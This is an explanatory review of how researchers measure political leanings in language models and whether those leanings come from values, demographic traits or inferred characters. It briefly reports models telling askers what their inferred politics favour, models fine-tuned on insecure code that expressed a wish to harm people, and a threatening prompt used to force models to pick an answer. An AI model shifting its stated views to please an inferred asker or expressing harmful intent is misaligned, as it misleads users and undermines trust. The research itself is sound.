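# Whether political ideology in language models comes from underlying values or from demographic traits

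## What it means to say that a language model has a political leaning

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from large amounts of text and generate replies to what users type. Their answers to political questions, on subjects such as taxes, migration and abortion, lean in recognisable directions, and most researchers who have measured this lean since the end of 2022 place it left of centre. But a model may answer quite differently if told to speak as a retired farmer or to put loyalty above fairness.

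Researchers explain these positions in three ways. The first is that they follow from a smaller set of moral and social values. The second is that the model associates them with a demographic description, such as an age, a sex or a region. The third is that the model infers a whole type of speaker and gives that speaker's usual values and opinions. All three explanations depend on what a political leaning means in a system that may have no convictions, and on how reliable the tests that measure it are.

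### From text to assistant

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until it predicts well which word comes next in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether that is the opening of a socialist pamphlet or of a libertarian blog. Because its output doesn't come from a single consistent speaker, a base model is hard to survey. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reviews the questionnaire studies, including one in which base models' answers varied so much with the phrasing that the researchers could not assess their bias.

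Developers then train the model on example conversations and human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they rate higher more likely. This training gives the model the habitual voice of a polite and helpful assistant. The default assistant is the model answering when nobody has assigned it another role.

Experimenters have two common ways of changing a finished model's answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of examples, which alters its parameters, so the change lasts. A persona prompt is an instruction in the conversation to answer as a described person, such as a 62-year-old nurse from rural Ohio. It does not alter the parameters, and its effect ends with the conversation.

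One question about abortion can therefore get three different answers from the same model. The model can answer as the default assistant, answer as the nurse, or, if asked, predict how most nurses in rural Ohio would answer. Only the prediction is about other people, so it can be accurate or inaccurate in a way that the other two answers cannot. A study that collects only one kind of answer provides little evidence about the other two.

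### The questionnaires

The Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on a public website, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent picks one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, one running from economic left to right and the other from socially libertarian to authoritarian.

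The weight of each answer affects a model's position more than the chart suggests. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts 18 statements toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that moving an answer from one extreme option to the other shifts the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. Each axis therefore spans about 20 points, and reversing three economic answers moves a model a sixth of the way across the economic axis.

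Opinion surveys come with a human yardstick. OpinionQA, which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built in 2023, reuses multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to a panel of Americans. One of them asks how much the ease of getting guns legally contributes to gun violence, with options from "a great deal" to "not at all". Because Pew knows who gave which answer, researchers can compare a model's spread of answers with that of Democrats, Republicans or any other group. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance. For a question with $K$ ordered options, let $F_m(k)$ and $F_g(k)$ be the shares of the model's and the group's answers that fall on option $k$ or an earlier one. Then

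$$d = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_m(k)-F_g(k)\right|$$

The distance is 0 when the model's answers have the same spread as the group's, and 1 when all of the model's answers are at one end of the scale and all of the group's are at the other. Suppose a group splits evenly between two neighbouring options out of four, and the model always gives one of those two. Half of the answers are then one step off out of a possible three, so the distance is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

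Other questionnaires ask about general standards rather than policy. The moral foundations questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents answer its 30 questions on a scale from 0 to 5. One question asks how relevant someone's emotional suffering is to judging right and wrong. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's value scales cover a wider range, including security, tradition, achievement and concern for all people. In one version, respondents read short portraits of people, such as someone who thinks everyone in the world should be treated equally, and rate how much each person resembles them.

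A political score and a value score can suggest different leanings. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) put the moral foundations questions to several versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, and most of the models' answers were closest to those of politically conservative people. Around the same time, other researchers found that ChatGPT scored on the libertarian left of the Political Compass. The contrast proves little because the models were different and are all now obsolete, but it is a reason not to infer a model's values from its political score.

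### A definition by behaviour

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) define a model as having an ideology if it expresses fairly stable positions under repeated questioning and those positions fit on the scales political scientists use for people. This definition does not require the model to have beliefs. Political scientists already use voting records to place legislators on a scale without examining their convictions. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote as legislators on 1,221 measures from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases as justices and answer 46 survey questions as voters, and compared them with the real legislators, justices and voters.

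A language model's political leaning is a stable pattern in the positions it expresses *under stated conditions*. A person's politics usually stay the same when the wording of a question or the company changes, but a model has a separate pattern of answers for each combination of role, instructions and settings, and any measurement captures only one of these patterns.

A model's answers to political questions do not reveal where its positions come from. Suppose a model backs a higher minimum wage, stricter gun laws and more foreign aid. It might represent equality as a value and apply it to each issue, it might have absorbed what young urban graduates tend to say, or it might be giving the opinions of a certain kind of courteous professional. Its answers would be the same in all three cases. Consistent answers do not reveal the source either. In people, party identity, reputation and the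 discomfort of holding conflicting views all push toward consistency. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that none of these forces acts on a model, whose consistency is a by-product of its parameters, its training data and the training that made it an assistant. Averages can also be misleading, since the models' overall scores looked moderate only because strongly partisan positions on particular topics offset one another.

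A model can have a leaning in this sense without persuading anyone. When the same team had voters discuss policy with models, the models that conversed naturally had no detectable effect on the voters' attitudes. Models instructed to argue one side moved attitudes by over 10 percentage points more than unsteered conversations did.

### Two measurements from 2026

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked the models behind several chatbots political questions designed by researchers, and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that all of the models leaned left, including Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Business Today gives the shares for the four best-known chatbots, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*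 lists the model versions.

| Model | Only left-leaning | Both kinds | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The test had only about thirty questions, since ChatGPT's model gave one purely right-leaning answer and that made up 3 percent of its total. Claude and Grok therefore differed by a single question in their number of left-leaning answers. They differed more in the rest of their answers, where Claude gave both sides and Grok often gave only the right-leaning one. One of Grok's right-leaning answers concerned trans rights, and The Decoder notes that its position matched Musk's public stance.

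In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), a Swedish team led from Chalmers University of Technology, measured whether texts written by language models argue for or against policy propositions. They used 107 propositions, 97 of them from online voting guides for Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as a blog post, a speech or a policy brief, in neutral, favourable and unfavourable wordings. They gave all 24,717 prompts to six models in Swedish and collected 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the responses on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with refusals in a separate category. Human coders have not yet finished checking these classifications.

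Under the neutral wording, GPT produced mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok produced mostly one-sided support on 50 and DeepSeek on 38, and no model wrote mostly against any proposition. Grok's support doesn't make it left-wing or right-wing, because "pro" means agreement with the proposition as worded, and some propositions are left-wing while others are right-wing. One calls for a wealth tax, for example, and another for lower taxes. The neutral wording is also sometimes slanted. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a case in favour.

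To compare the models with political parties, the team scored every model from −2 to +2 on each issue and averaged its distance from each of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. However, no difference between parties remained significant after statistical correction, and Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. The distances are somewhat suspect because the voting guides code a party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced text would therefore still be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party most often chose the milder answers. GPT's closeness to the Social Democrats, in particular, may reflect little more than this scoring effect.

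Scores on individual issues are more informative. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. A higher score is the more conservative answer only on the second proposal, so Grok was more conservative than the others' average on both.

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided of the four in the Post's test but the most balanced of the six in the Swedish one. The two teams used different versions of the model, in different languages, and answering a direct question is a different task from writing a speech. Results may also differ in ordinary use. Bruinsma notes in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the team examined the models in isolation, without the history that builds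 up with regular use.

### What a forced choice does to the answer

Both of those studies scored written answers, but much of the earlier evidence comes from tests that required the model to choose a listed option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test, and ten of those papers used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. When they removed that requirement, four of the ten models they tested gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 argued both sides. The harshest prompt used to force a choice warned that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother. If a model takes a side only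 under that sort of pressure, its choice is poor evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

Wording mattered as well. GPT-3.5 sat at (−1.5, −1.9) on the compass when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the statements, and at (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt told it to state its opinion. That is a longer move than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart, although the model stayed in the libertarian left throughout. Repeating one prompt many times does not cure this. *Navigating the digital spectrum* splits the variance of a coordinate $C$ over prompt wordings $s$ into two parts:

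$$\mathrm{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)] + \mathrm{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$$

The first term of the sum is the randomness in a model's answers to a single wording, which averages out with repetition. The second term is how much the average answer changes between wordings, and only a test with many wordings can reveal it.

Röttger and colleagues then asked for blog posts and opinion pieces instead of ticked boxes, still with a clear stance. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. Random instability would produce shifts in both directions, so the pattern probably reflects some habit tied to the format. It could be acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which *Framing the Narrative*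 (2026) lists as a risk of multiple-choice tests. It could also be a habit of disagreeing in free text.

Newer models have the same problem. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected posts by politicians in 23 countries and measured models' stances toward them in three ways: by multiple choice, by a direct reply and by a comment on the quoted post. For Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, they kept only the cases in which at least four of five multiple-choice answers agreed. Even then, all three methods gave the same stance in only 48.9% of cases. Some of the mismatches were between a hedged answer and a clear stance, not between opposite stances. Osman and colleagues also found that assistants answer neutrally more often than the base models they come from (22.1% against 3.1% for Gemma), and the Political Compass doesn't offer a neutral answer.

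A model may infer from a questionnaire who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models 500 strongly partisan Pew questions. By default, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of them. That share fell to 14–43% when an added phrase identified the asker as a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when it identified the asker as a progressive Democrat. Asked to describe the likely asker behind the plain prompt, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their descriptions, often citing the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel grant that a model's account of its own inferences is weak evidence, but the measured shift in answers does not depend on such accounts.

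A model's measured leaning also depends on what the questions are about. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) kept the forced choice and compared models' answers to a Swiss voting-guide questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums. The models agreed most with parties of the left on the questionnaire, but on the referendums eight leading models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate. A scoring scheme could easily count this tendency to vote no as ideology. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a common defence of the Political Compass, that models lean the same way across many questionnaires. Barmettler's result weakens this defence because those questionnaires are all abstract.

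Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in Political Compass results and the phrasing explained under 2%. If that holds up, a single coordinate is still unreliable, but comparisons between two models are more reliable when both get the same questions in the same words. By the same logic, so are comparisons of one model with and without a persona prompt.

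## Values, demographic traits and characters as three explanations

A model may become less favourable to gun control when a prompt tells it to answer as a 62-year-old nurse from rural Ohio. If nothing else in the prompt changed, the description caused the shift, but it could have done so in several ways. The model may associate the opinion directly with older people in rural areas. It may infer that the nurse values self-reliance and derive her answer from that. Or it may match the description to a familiar kind of person, fill in details the prompt didn't give, such as her church, pickup truck and voting record, and answer as that person would.

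### From the cue to the answer

A cue is any detail in a prompt or in training data that changes a model's political answers. Each explanation puts a different step between the cue and the answer:

- Value explanation: cue → value → the option that best serves the value on each issue
- Demographic explanation: cue → group trait → the group's usual answer on each issue
- Character explanation: cue → type of speaker → that speaker's values, loyalties and habits → answer

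Under the value explanation, a model's positions on separate issues follow from a smaller set of values that it represents and applies. If the cue leads to the value "equality comes first", the model should favour the more equal option on taxes, school places and hospital waiting lists. Replacing that value should change its answers on all three issues, but not on issues that don't involve equality. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from social psychology, where many researchers treat ideology as a consequence of moral intuitions.

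The demographic explanation is that a model links political positions through the groups that hold them, not through values. For example, a model can learn from its training text that retired farmers tend to oppose fuel taxes, and learn separately that they tend to support farm subsidies.

Under the character explanation, the model infers a type of speaker, including their values, party, job and tone of voice. Traits and values are both evidence about who is speaking, so the model might infer much the same speaker from "you are a retired army officer" as from "you respect authority".

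### Two meanings of "surface"

Yuan and colleagues contrast explicit moral values with "surface-level persona descriptors" such as race, gender and occupation. They call these descriptors largely statistical proxies, meaning that they correlate with political leanings but do not represent the value commitments behind them. "Surface" can also mean that a disposition is easy to overwrite. In people, a trait often has one of these properties without the other. An accent may predict someone's opinion of farm subsidies without causing it, and it can last for life. A bad mood can cause a harsh answer and pass within an hour.

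In models too, how much something shapes the answers can differ from how hard it is to change. A value might produce all of a model's answers and still be overridden by a single sentence, as in the experiments where Yuan's team told models to endorse or reject a value. A model might also keep using a stereotype about a group despite every instruction to ignore it, even if the stereotype is only a proxy. If a little fine-tuning reverses a model's leaning, the leaning was easy to overwrite, but it may or may not have come from values.

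A stated value can act as a proxy for a type of person. If a prompt tells a model that it puts equality first, the model may infer that it is playing a left-wing voter and give all of that voter's positions, including some that have nothing to do with equality. In that case, the value explanation is false even though the prompt mentions a value.

### Why party is neither a trait nor a value

Persona prompts often include a party, and researchers sometimes list it alongside age and region. Party differs from those traits because political positions are part of what belonging to a party means. Describing a persona as Republican partly answers a question about taxes, whereas a persona's age is only correlated with the answer.

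Party isn't a value either, because it can lead people to support opposite policies. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so the political scientists Barber and Pope told some respondents about a liberal statement of his and others about a conservative one. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology*, they told people in one question that Trump supported raising the minimum wage to over $10 an hour, then asked for their own view. Strong Republicans and self-described conservatives were among those most likely to follow him in either direction. A value such as equality or self-reliance could not have led the same person to support both a higher minimum wage and no increase.

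A person's party can also change how a value seems to apply. In the four studies of *Party over policy* (2003), people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on their party's reported position, which outweighed both the policy's content and their own ideological beliefs. The fourth study traced the effect to changes in what people assumed about the policy and in the moral connotations they saw in it. Participants denied that their party had influenced them.

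A party label therefore combines a loyalty with a set of positions. An experiment will make either demographics or values look powerful, depending on how it classifies the label. This problem affects an influential 2023 method in which Argyle and colleagues built "silicon samples", simulated respondents meant to match a national population. They described the respondents by both demographic variables and political beliefs, so a sample's overall success can't show which part of the description was responsible.

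### The character account

The character explanation began as a description of base models. Most texts have speakers, so predicting how a text continues requires some ability to predict what the speaker would say next. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling the model a simulator and the speakers it produces simulacra. A simulator can write both sides of a debate between a socialist and a libertarian without holding either view.

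Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and keeps to it, but a chatbot doesn't settle on one unless it writes the choice down somewhere. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that a chatbot's character works the same way. The model starts with a range of possible characters, and the conversation narrows the range. They conclude that the base model has no authentic voice underneath, only "role-play all the way down". They leave open whether the network explicitly represents the characters.

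Their argument was mainly about base models, whereas most political tests use finished assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the account to these. The three researchers, at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, say that the idea is not original to them. In their view the first stage of training teaches the network a range of personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems in the text. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example counts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. In symbols, if $k$ is a possible persona and $y_i$ is the response that training rewards for input $x_i$, then

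$$P(k \mid \text{training}) \propto P(k)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, k)$$

A hypothetical case shows how this could produce a political leaning without any political training. Suppose the network starts with two equally likely personas, a courteous professional and an online partisan. Training rewards a polite reply to an insult, which the professional would give 90% of the time and the partisan 30%. The professional's probability rises from 50% to 75%, and a second such example raises it to 90%. If courteous professionals in the training text mostly lean left, the Assistant will lean left too.

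Marks and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. Afterwards, it answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. They also discuss models trained to write insecure computer code, some of which went on to express a wish to harm people. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not produce this broader change. The character account explains the difference well, because a request for bad code makes writing it a sign of obedience rather than malice.

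The claim has two limits that matter for politics. In *The Persona Selection Model*, training leaves a range of Assistants, which a conversation can narrow further, so the Assistant need not be one coherent character in every context. The paper also leaves open whether persona accounts for everything an assistant does.

### How one explanation can absorb the others

A character has values and a social position, so a result that favours either rival can also count as a result about characters. Let $c$ be the description in a prompt, $a$ an answer to a given question and $k$ a character. The character explanation amounts to

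$$P(a \mid c)=\sum_k P(a \mid k)\,P(k \mid c)$$

Under this formula, the model's answers are a blend of what different characters would say, weighted by how well each character fits the description. The formula reduces to the value explanation if the characters' political differences come only from their values, and to the demographic explanation if those differences come only from group traits. If every prompt can have its own character, with whatever opinions the data require, the formula can fit any result and therefore predicts nothing.

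Incoherent answers don't necessarily count against the character explanation. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned correctly that it does, replied that it does not, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network was trying to combine two beliefs about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says no to simple arithmetic questions. They may be right, but the same reasoning could explain any political inconsistency as a poor performance of a consistent character.

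Researchers can test the character explanation against the other two only if they name a small set of character types beforehand and take each type's opinions from surveys or text, not from the model's own answers. The three explanations may also describe different parts of one mechanism. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that personas with opposed preferences partly share an internal representation of what they prefer. If the explanations do fit together, the character would determine what counts as good, and a process shared across characters would evaluate options by that standard.

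### Where the predictions differ

| Situation | Value explanation | Demographic explanation | Character explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's traits and values conflict | The answer follows the values | The answer follows the traits | The answer follows the closest familiar type, or varies between types |
| The prompt does not mention the issue | The answer changes if the value bears on the issue | The answer changes if the group has a usual position | The answer changes along with the type's other opinions |
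| The training text does not cover the issue | The value still favours an option | There is no group position to give | The model extends the type's usual reactions |
| The prompt has new wording but the same meaning | No change | No change | A change only if the wording suggests a different speaker |

The two rows on missing issues are easy to confuse. If a prompt mentions only equality and the model then supports same-sex marriage, it may have applied the value, or it may have relied on a learned association, since people who talk about equality usually support same-sex marriage. An issue on which no group has a known position is more informative. For example, a town might have to allot berths on a new ferry by either lottery or auction. A model that applies equality should choose the lottery even though no party has discussed the ferry. This test isn't conclusive either, because old arguments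 about auctions may be similar enough for the model to reuse.

Rewording raises a practical problem, since models change their answers under edits that should make no difference. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. As a control, they only paraphrased a sentence in each question, and the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence of gender bias.

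Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every such edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond ordinary sensitivity to wording. The method can still detect real effects, such as a small gender bias, consistent in direction, when a model had to identify people's occupations from short biographies. A political experiment that changes "man" to "woman" needs the same control, and a steady shift to the left or right is better evidence than a count of changed answers. A paraphrase is a less neutral control for the character explanation, because slang or formal grammar can itself suggest a particular kind of speaker.

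The predictions also depend on whose answer the experimenter wants.

The default assistant has no assigned description, so researchers can't give it conflicting traits and values. To explain its leaning by demographics, they have to name a group whose opinions it reproduces, perhaps the people who wrote most of its training text or rated its answers. To explain it by values, they have to predict its positions on new issues from its positions on old ones. If the leaning belongs to a character, training that changes the assistant's manner could change its politics too. Aldahoul and colleagues found offsetting partisan positions, some to the left of strong Democrats and others to the right of strong Republicans. These broadly persisted when they removed the instruction to play a voter or legislator. This mixture fits badly with a character who follows one party's line, but it could fit a value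 that cuts across both parties.

A played character allows a much cleaner test, because the experimenter can set its traits and values independently. But the assistant's own political leaning may affect every character it plays. If all of them are ten points too far to the left, that shift is an error in how the assistant plays them and doesn't explain why one character differs from another.

When a model predicts a third person's opinions, the prediction should be judged on accuracy. If age still predicts opinions among real people who share the same values, a good prediction should use age, so a demographic effect of the right size is not a defect. Such an effect shows that the model has learned something about the population, but it does not show that the assistant's own positions come from demographics. Yuan and colleagues separate these tasks by asking models for their own answer under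 a moral profile, for a prediction of how a person with that profile would answer, and for the option most likely to appeal to a voter with that profile. The last task calls for a strategist's judgement, which could differ from the voter's actual opinion.

### Four invented people

The simplest way to compare values with traits is to cross them, so that every value appears with every set of traits. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls for the same kind of design for a study that had varied language and identity together. Suppose an experimenter describes four people to a model and asks how strongly each would support redistributing income, on a scale from 0 to 100. Left-typical traits are more common among left-wing voters, and right-typical traits are more common among right-wing voters. The figures are invented.

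| | Left-typical traits | Right-typical traits |
|---|---|---|
| Puts equality first | 78 | 70 |
| Puts authority first | 34 | 26 |

The equality-minded people average 74 and the authority-minded people 30, so the value effect is 44 points. The people with left-typical traits average 56 and the others 48, so the demographic effect is 8 points.

Three tests use this table. The conflict-case test compares the two people whose traits and values point in opposite political directions. The equality-minded person with right-typical traits scores 70 and the authority-minded person with left-typical traits scores 34, so the answers depend mainly on values. In the proxy test, the prompt states the person's values, and traits still shift the score by 8 points. In this example, then, traits are more than a stand-in for the stated value.

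The mediation test also needs a measurement from prompts that describe only the traits. Suppose those prompts produce a 20-point gap between left-typical and right-typical people, and adding their values to the prompts cuts the gap to 8. The 12-point reduction may be the part of the gap that came from values the model had inferred from the traits. If so, 60% of the original demographic effect came through values.

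That reading assumes, among other things, that the stated value completely replaces the inferred one. If the model still takes a right-typical person to be less committed to equality than a left-typical person, values also account for some of the remaining 8 points.

Traits and values must not interact, either. In the table they don't, since the demographic gap is 8 in both rows. But suppose the scores were 74 and 74 for the equality-minded people, and 38 and 22 for the authority-minded ones. The average effects would still be 44 and 8, but the demographic gap would be 0 in one row and 16 in the other. Stating a value would then remove either 20 or 4 points of the gap, depending on which value the experimenter chose. Political scientists call the gap that remains at one fixed value a controlled direct effect. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) recommend it in *Explaining Causal Findings Without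 Bias* because the usual practice of controlling for an intermediate variable and checking whether the original effect disappears can give biased results.

Another assumption is that stating a value changes nothing else, and models often violate it. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products. When they raised a product's price, the model also filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, although the experiment was supposed to hold these constant. Human participants bought less as prices rose, whereas the model's purchases first rose with price and then fell. Similarly, the words "puts equality first" may change which party a model infers, and that change may account for the missing 12 points.

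Adding the party to the prompt would settle that but cause a different problem. Gui and Toubia point out that mentioning a detail in a prompt makes it artificially prominent. Traits might matter less in the longer prompt simply because the model has more details to weigh. Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model what the experiment varies, which improved the simulation of human choices in their tests. This suits predictions about other people but is riskier for measuring the assistant's own opinions, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that these shift with the kind of person who seems to be asking.

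If values account for 12 points in the invented figures, and the difference between the two values is worth 44, the model must infer equality-mindedness about 27 percentage points (12/44) more often from left-typical traits. An experimenter can test this by describing only the traits and asking the model for the person's main value. A difference near 27 points would support the mediation reading, and one near zero would count heavily against it.

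The averages alone can't separate the value explanation from the character explanation. The equality-minded person with right-typical traits could score 70 because the answers all lie close to 70, which fits the value explanation better. The model could also reach that average by playing a standard left-winger, at 78, in about 85% of conversations and a standard right-winger, at 26, in the rest, which the character explanation allows. Follow-up questions in the same conversation would help, because a model that has settled on the right-winger should give right-wing answers on other issues too. A survey that asks each question in a fresh conversation would miss this pattern.

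### A value that never disagrees with the party

Suppose a model always answers "equality" when asked for its highest value. It supports higher taxes on the rich and cites equality as its reason. It also supports a housing subsidy that left-wing parties favour, although most of the money goes to well-off tenants. Across a hundred issues, it cites equality whenever equality agrees with the usual left-wing position, and never otherwise.

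The value explanation is false of this model. A value ranks outcomes across separate issues, but here the party's position determines the ranking. The model's mentions of equality are answers that also need explaining. The demographic explanation also fails, because no group trait helps produce the answers, and a party's set of positions isn't a group trait. The character explanation fits easily, because many people profess a principle but vote with their party. Because it fits so easily, the case is weak evidence for it unless someone predicted this particular partisan beforehand.

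The model might instead be applying an egalitarian value but misclassifying the subsidy as egalitarian. The participants in *Party over policy* saw a policy's moral connotations differently depending on which party backed it, and a model might likewise make this mistake because the left supports the subsidy. The experimenter can test for the mistake by stating who receives the money and asking which option leaves incomes more equal, before asking for a position. If the model answers that ending the subsidy would, and still supports the subsidy, the mistake does not explain its support.

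Researchers can test the effect of party directly by keeping the facts about the subsidy fixed and swapping the parties' positions, so that the right supports it and the left opposes it. A model that applies equality should oppose the subsidy in both versions. A model that follows the left-wing package should switch from support to opposition, and may well cite equality as its reason both times.

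## Whether values produce ideology in people

The model that cites equality only when equality suits its party is an invented case, but some political scientists think many voters behave that way. If they are right, the value explanation of language models borrows from a doubtful theory about people. The borrowed argument has five steps:

1. People have moral intuitions before they have political opinions.
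2. These intuitions differ between left and right.
3. The differences in intuition cause differences in political position.
4. Text that people write has the same structure, with positions that follow from moral concerns.
5. A language model trained on that text learns the structure and uses it.

Psychologists have good evidence that people on the left and right report different moral concerns. They have much less evidence that those concerns cause people's political views, and most of the dispute is about whether they do.

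### Four studies of moral foundations

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to describe differences between cultures. They looked for moral concerns that appear in many societies and have plausible evolutionary explanations, and settled on the five that the moral foundations questionnaire measures. According to the theory, people are born with an early form of all five concerns, which upbringing and culture then revise.

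Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, applied moral foundations theory to politics. They predicted that liberals (in the American sense, people on the left) would rely mainly on care and fairness, which protect individuals. They expected conservatives to rely more evenly on all five foundations, including loyalty, authority and purity, which they called "binding" because they hold groups together.

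In their first study, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their judgements of right and wrong. The researchers avoided topics such as gun rights so that participants would not base their answers on what they knew liberals and conservatives believed. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives to care and fairness, and lower ratings to the binding foundations, in the United States, Britain and elsewhere. Demographics mattered much less. With the other variables held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in political identity was associated with an average difference of about 0.25 standard deviations in the ratings. The equivalent figures for age, gender, income and education were between 0.05 and 0.09.

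The second study gave 2,212 people in the United States concrete statements as well, such as one about a soldier who obeys an order he disagrees with. The political differences were larger this time, and the largest was for loyalty, at 0.67. But the loyalty statements were a poor measure of any one thing. Their alpha, which estimates the share of variation in a score that isn't random error, was only 0.24.

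One result of the third study went against the prediction. Graham and colleagues asked 8,193 people how much money they would need to do things such as kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. Conservatives asked for more to violate the binding foundations, as expected. After adjustment for age, gender, education and religious attendance, they also asked for slightly more to violate care and fairness. The researchers suggest that conservatives are more reluctant to trade away any moral rule, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data. The result also means that the gap on care and fairness depends on how the question is asked.

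The same study included 1,034 libertarians, whose moral profile was closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. Graham and colleagues note that libertarians may still support the Republican Party for economic reasons. People with similar moral scores can therefore support opposing parties.

Only the fourth study dealt with text, so it bears most directly on language models. The researchers compared 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, a very liberal denomination, with 34 from Southern Baptist churches, a conservative one. They counted how often the sermons used 295 words and word stems linked to the foundations. Authority words made up 0.98% of the Baptist sermons and 0.46% of the Unitarian ones, while care words made up 0.26% of the Baptist sermons and 0.44% of the Unitarian ones. Contrary to expectation, the Unitarians used loyalty words more than twice as often as the Baptists.

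Raters then read 3,281 uses of the most telling words in context, without knowing where the passages came from. Unitarians had often used words such as "individual" to reject group loyalty. The raters took this into account and found that the Baptists expressed more group loyalty, whereas a word count alone would have shown the opposite. A language model predicts each word from its context, so it could in principle learn the difference between praising loyalty and criticising it.

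The researchers had first tried speeches from party conventions, but these contained so many policy proposals and appeals to the political centre that word counts could not extract any distinctive moral content. Sermons are a tiny part of a language model's training text, and convention speeches are probably more typical of political text. Although the sermon study is good evidence that moral differences show up in some writing, it is therefore weak evidence that they organise political writing in general.

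Graham and colleagues describe the questionnaires' relevance ratings as people's theories about their own moral judgement, which may differ from how they actually judge. Some of the questions also mix morality with politics. Van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict* that a question about loyalty to one's country is likely to get different answers from one about loyalty to one's labour union. They also cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which the weakest average correlation between a foundation and political orientation was 0.15 in size, or about 2% of the variation between people.

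### Loose opinions and core values

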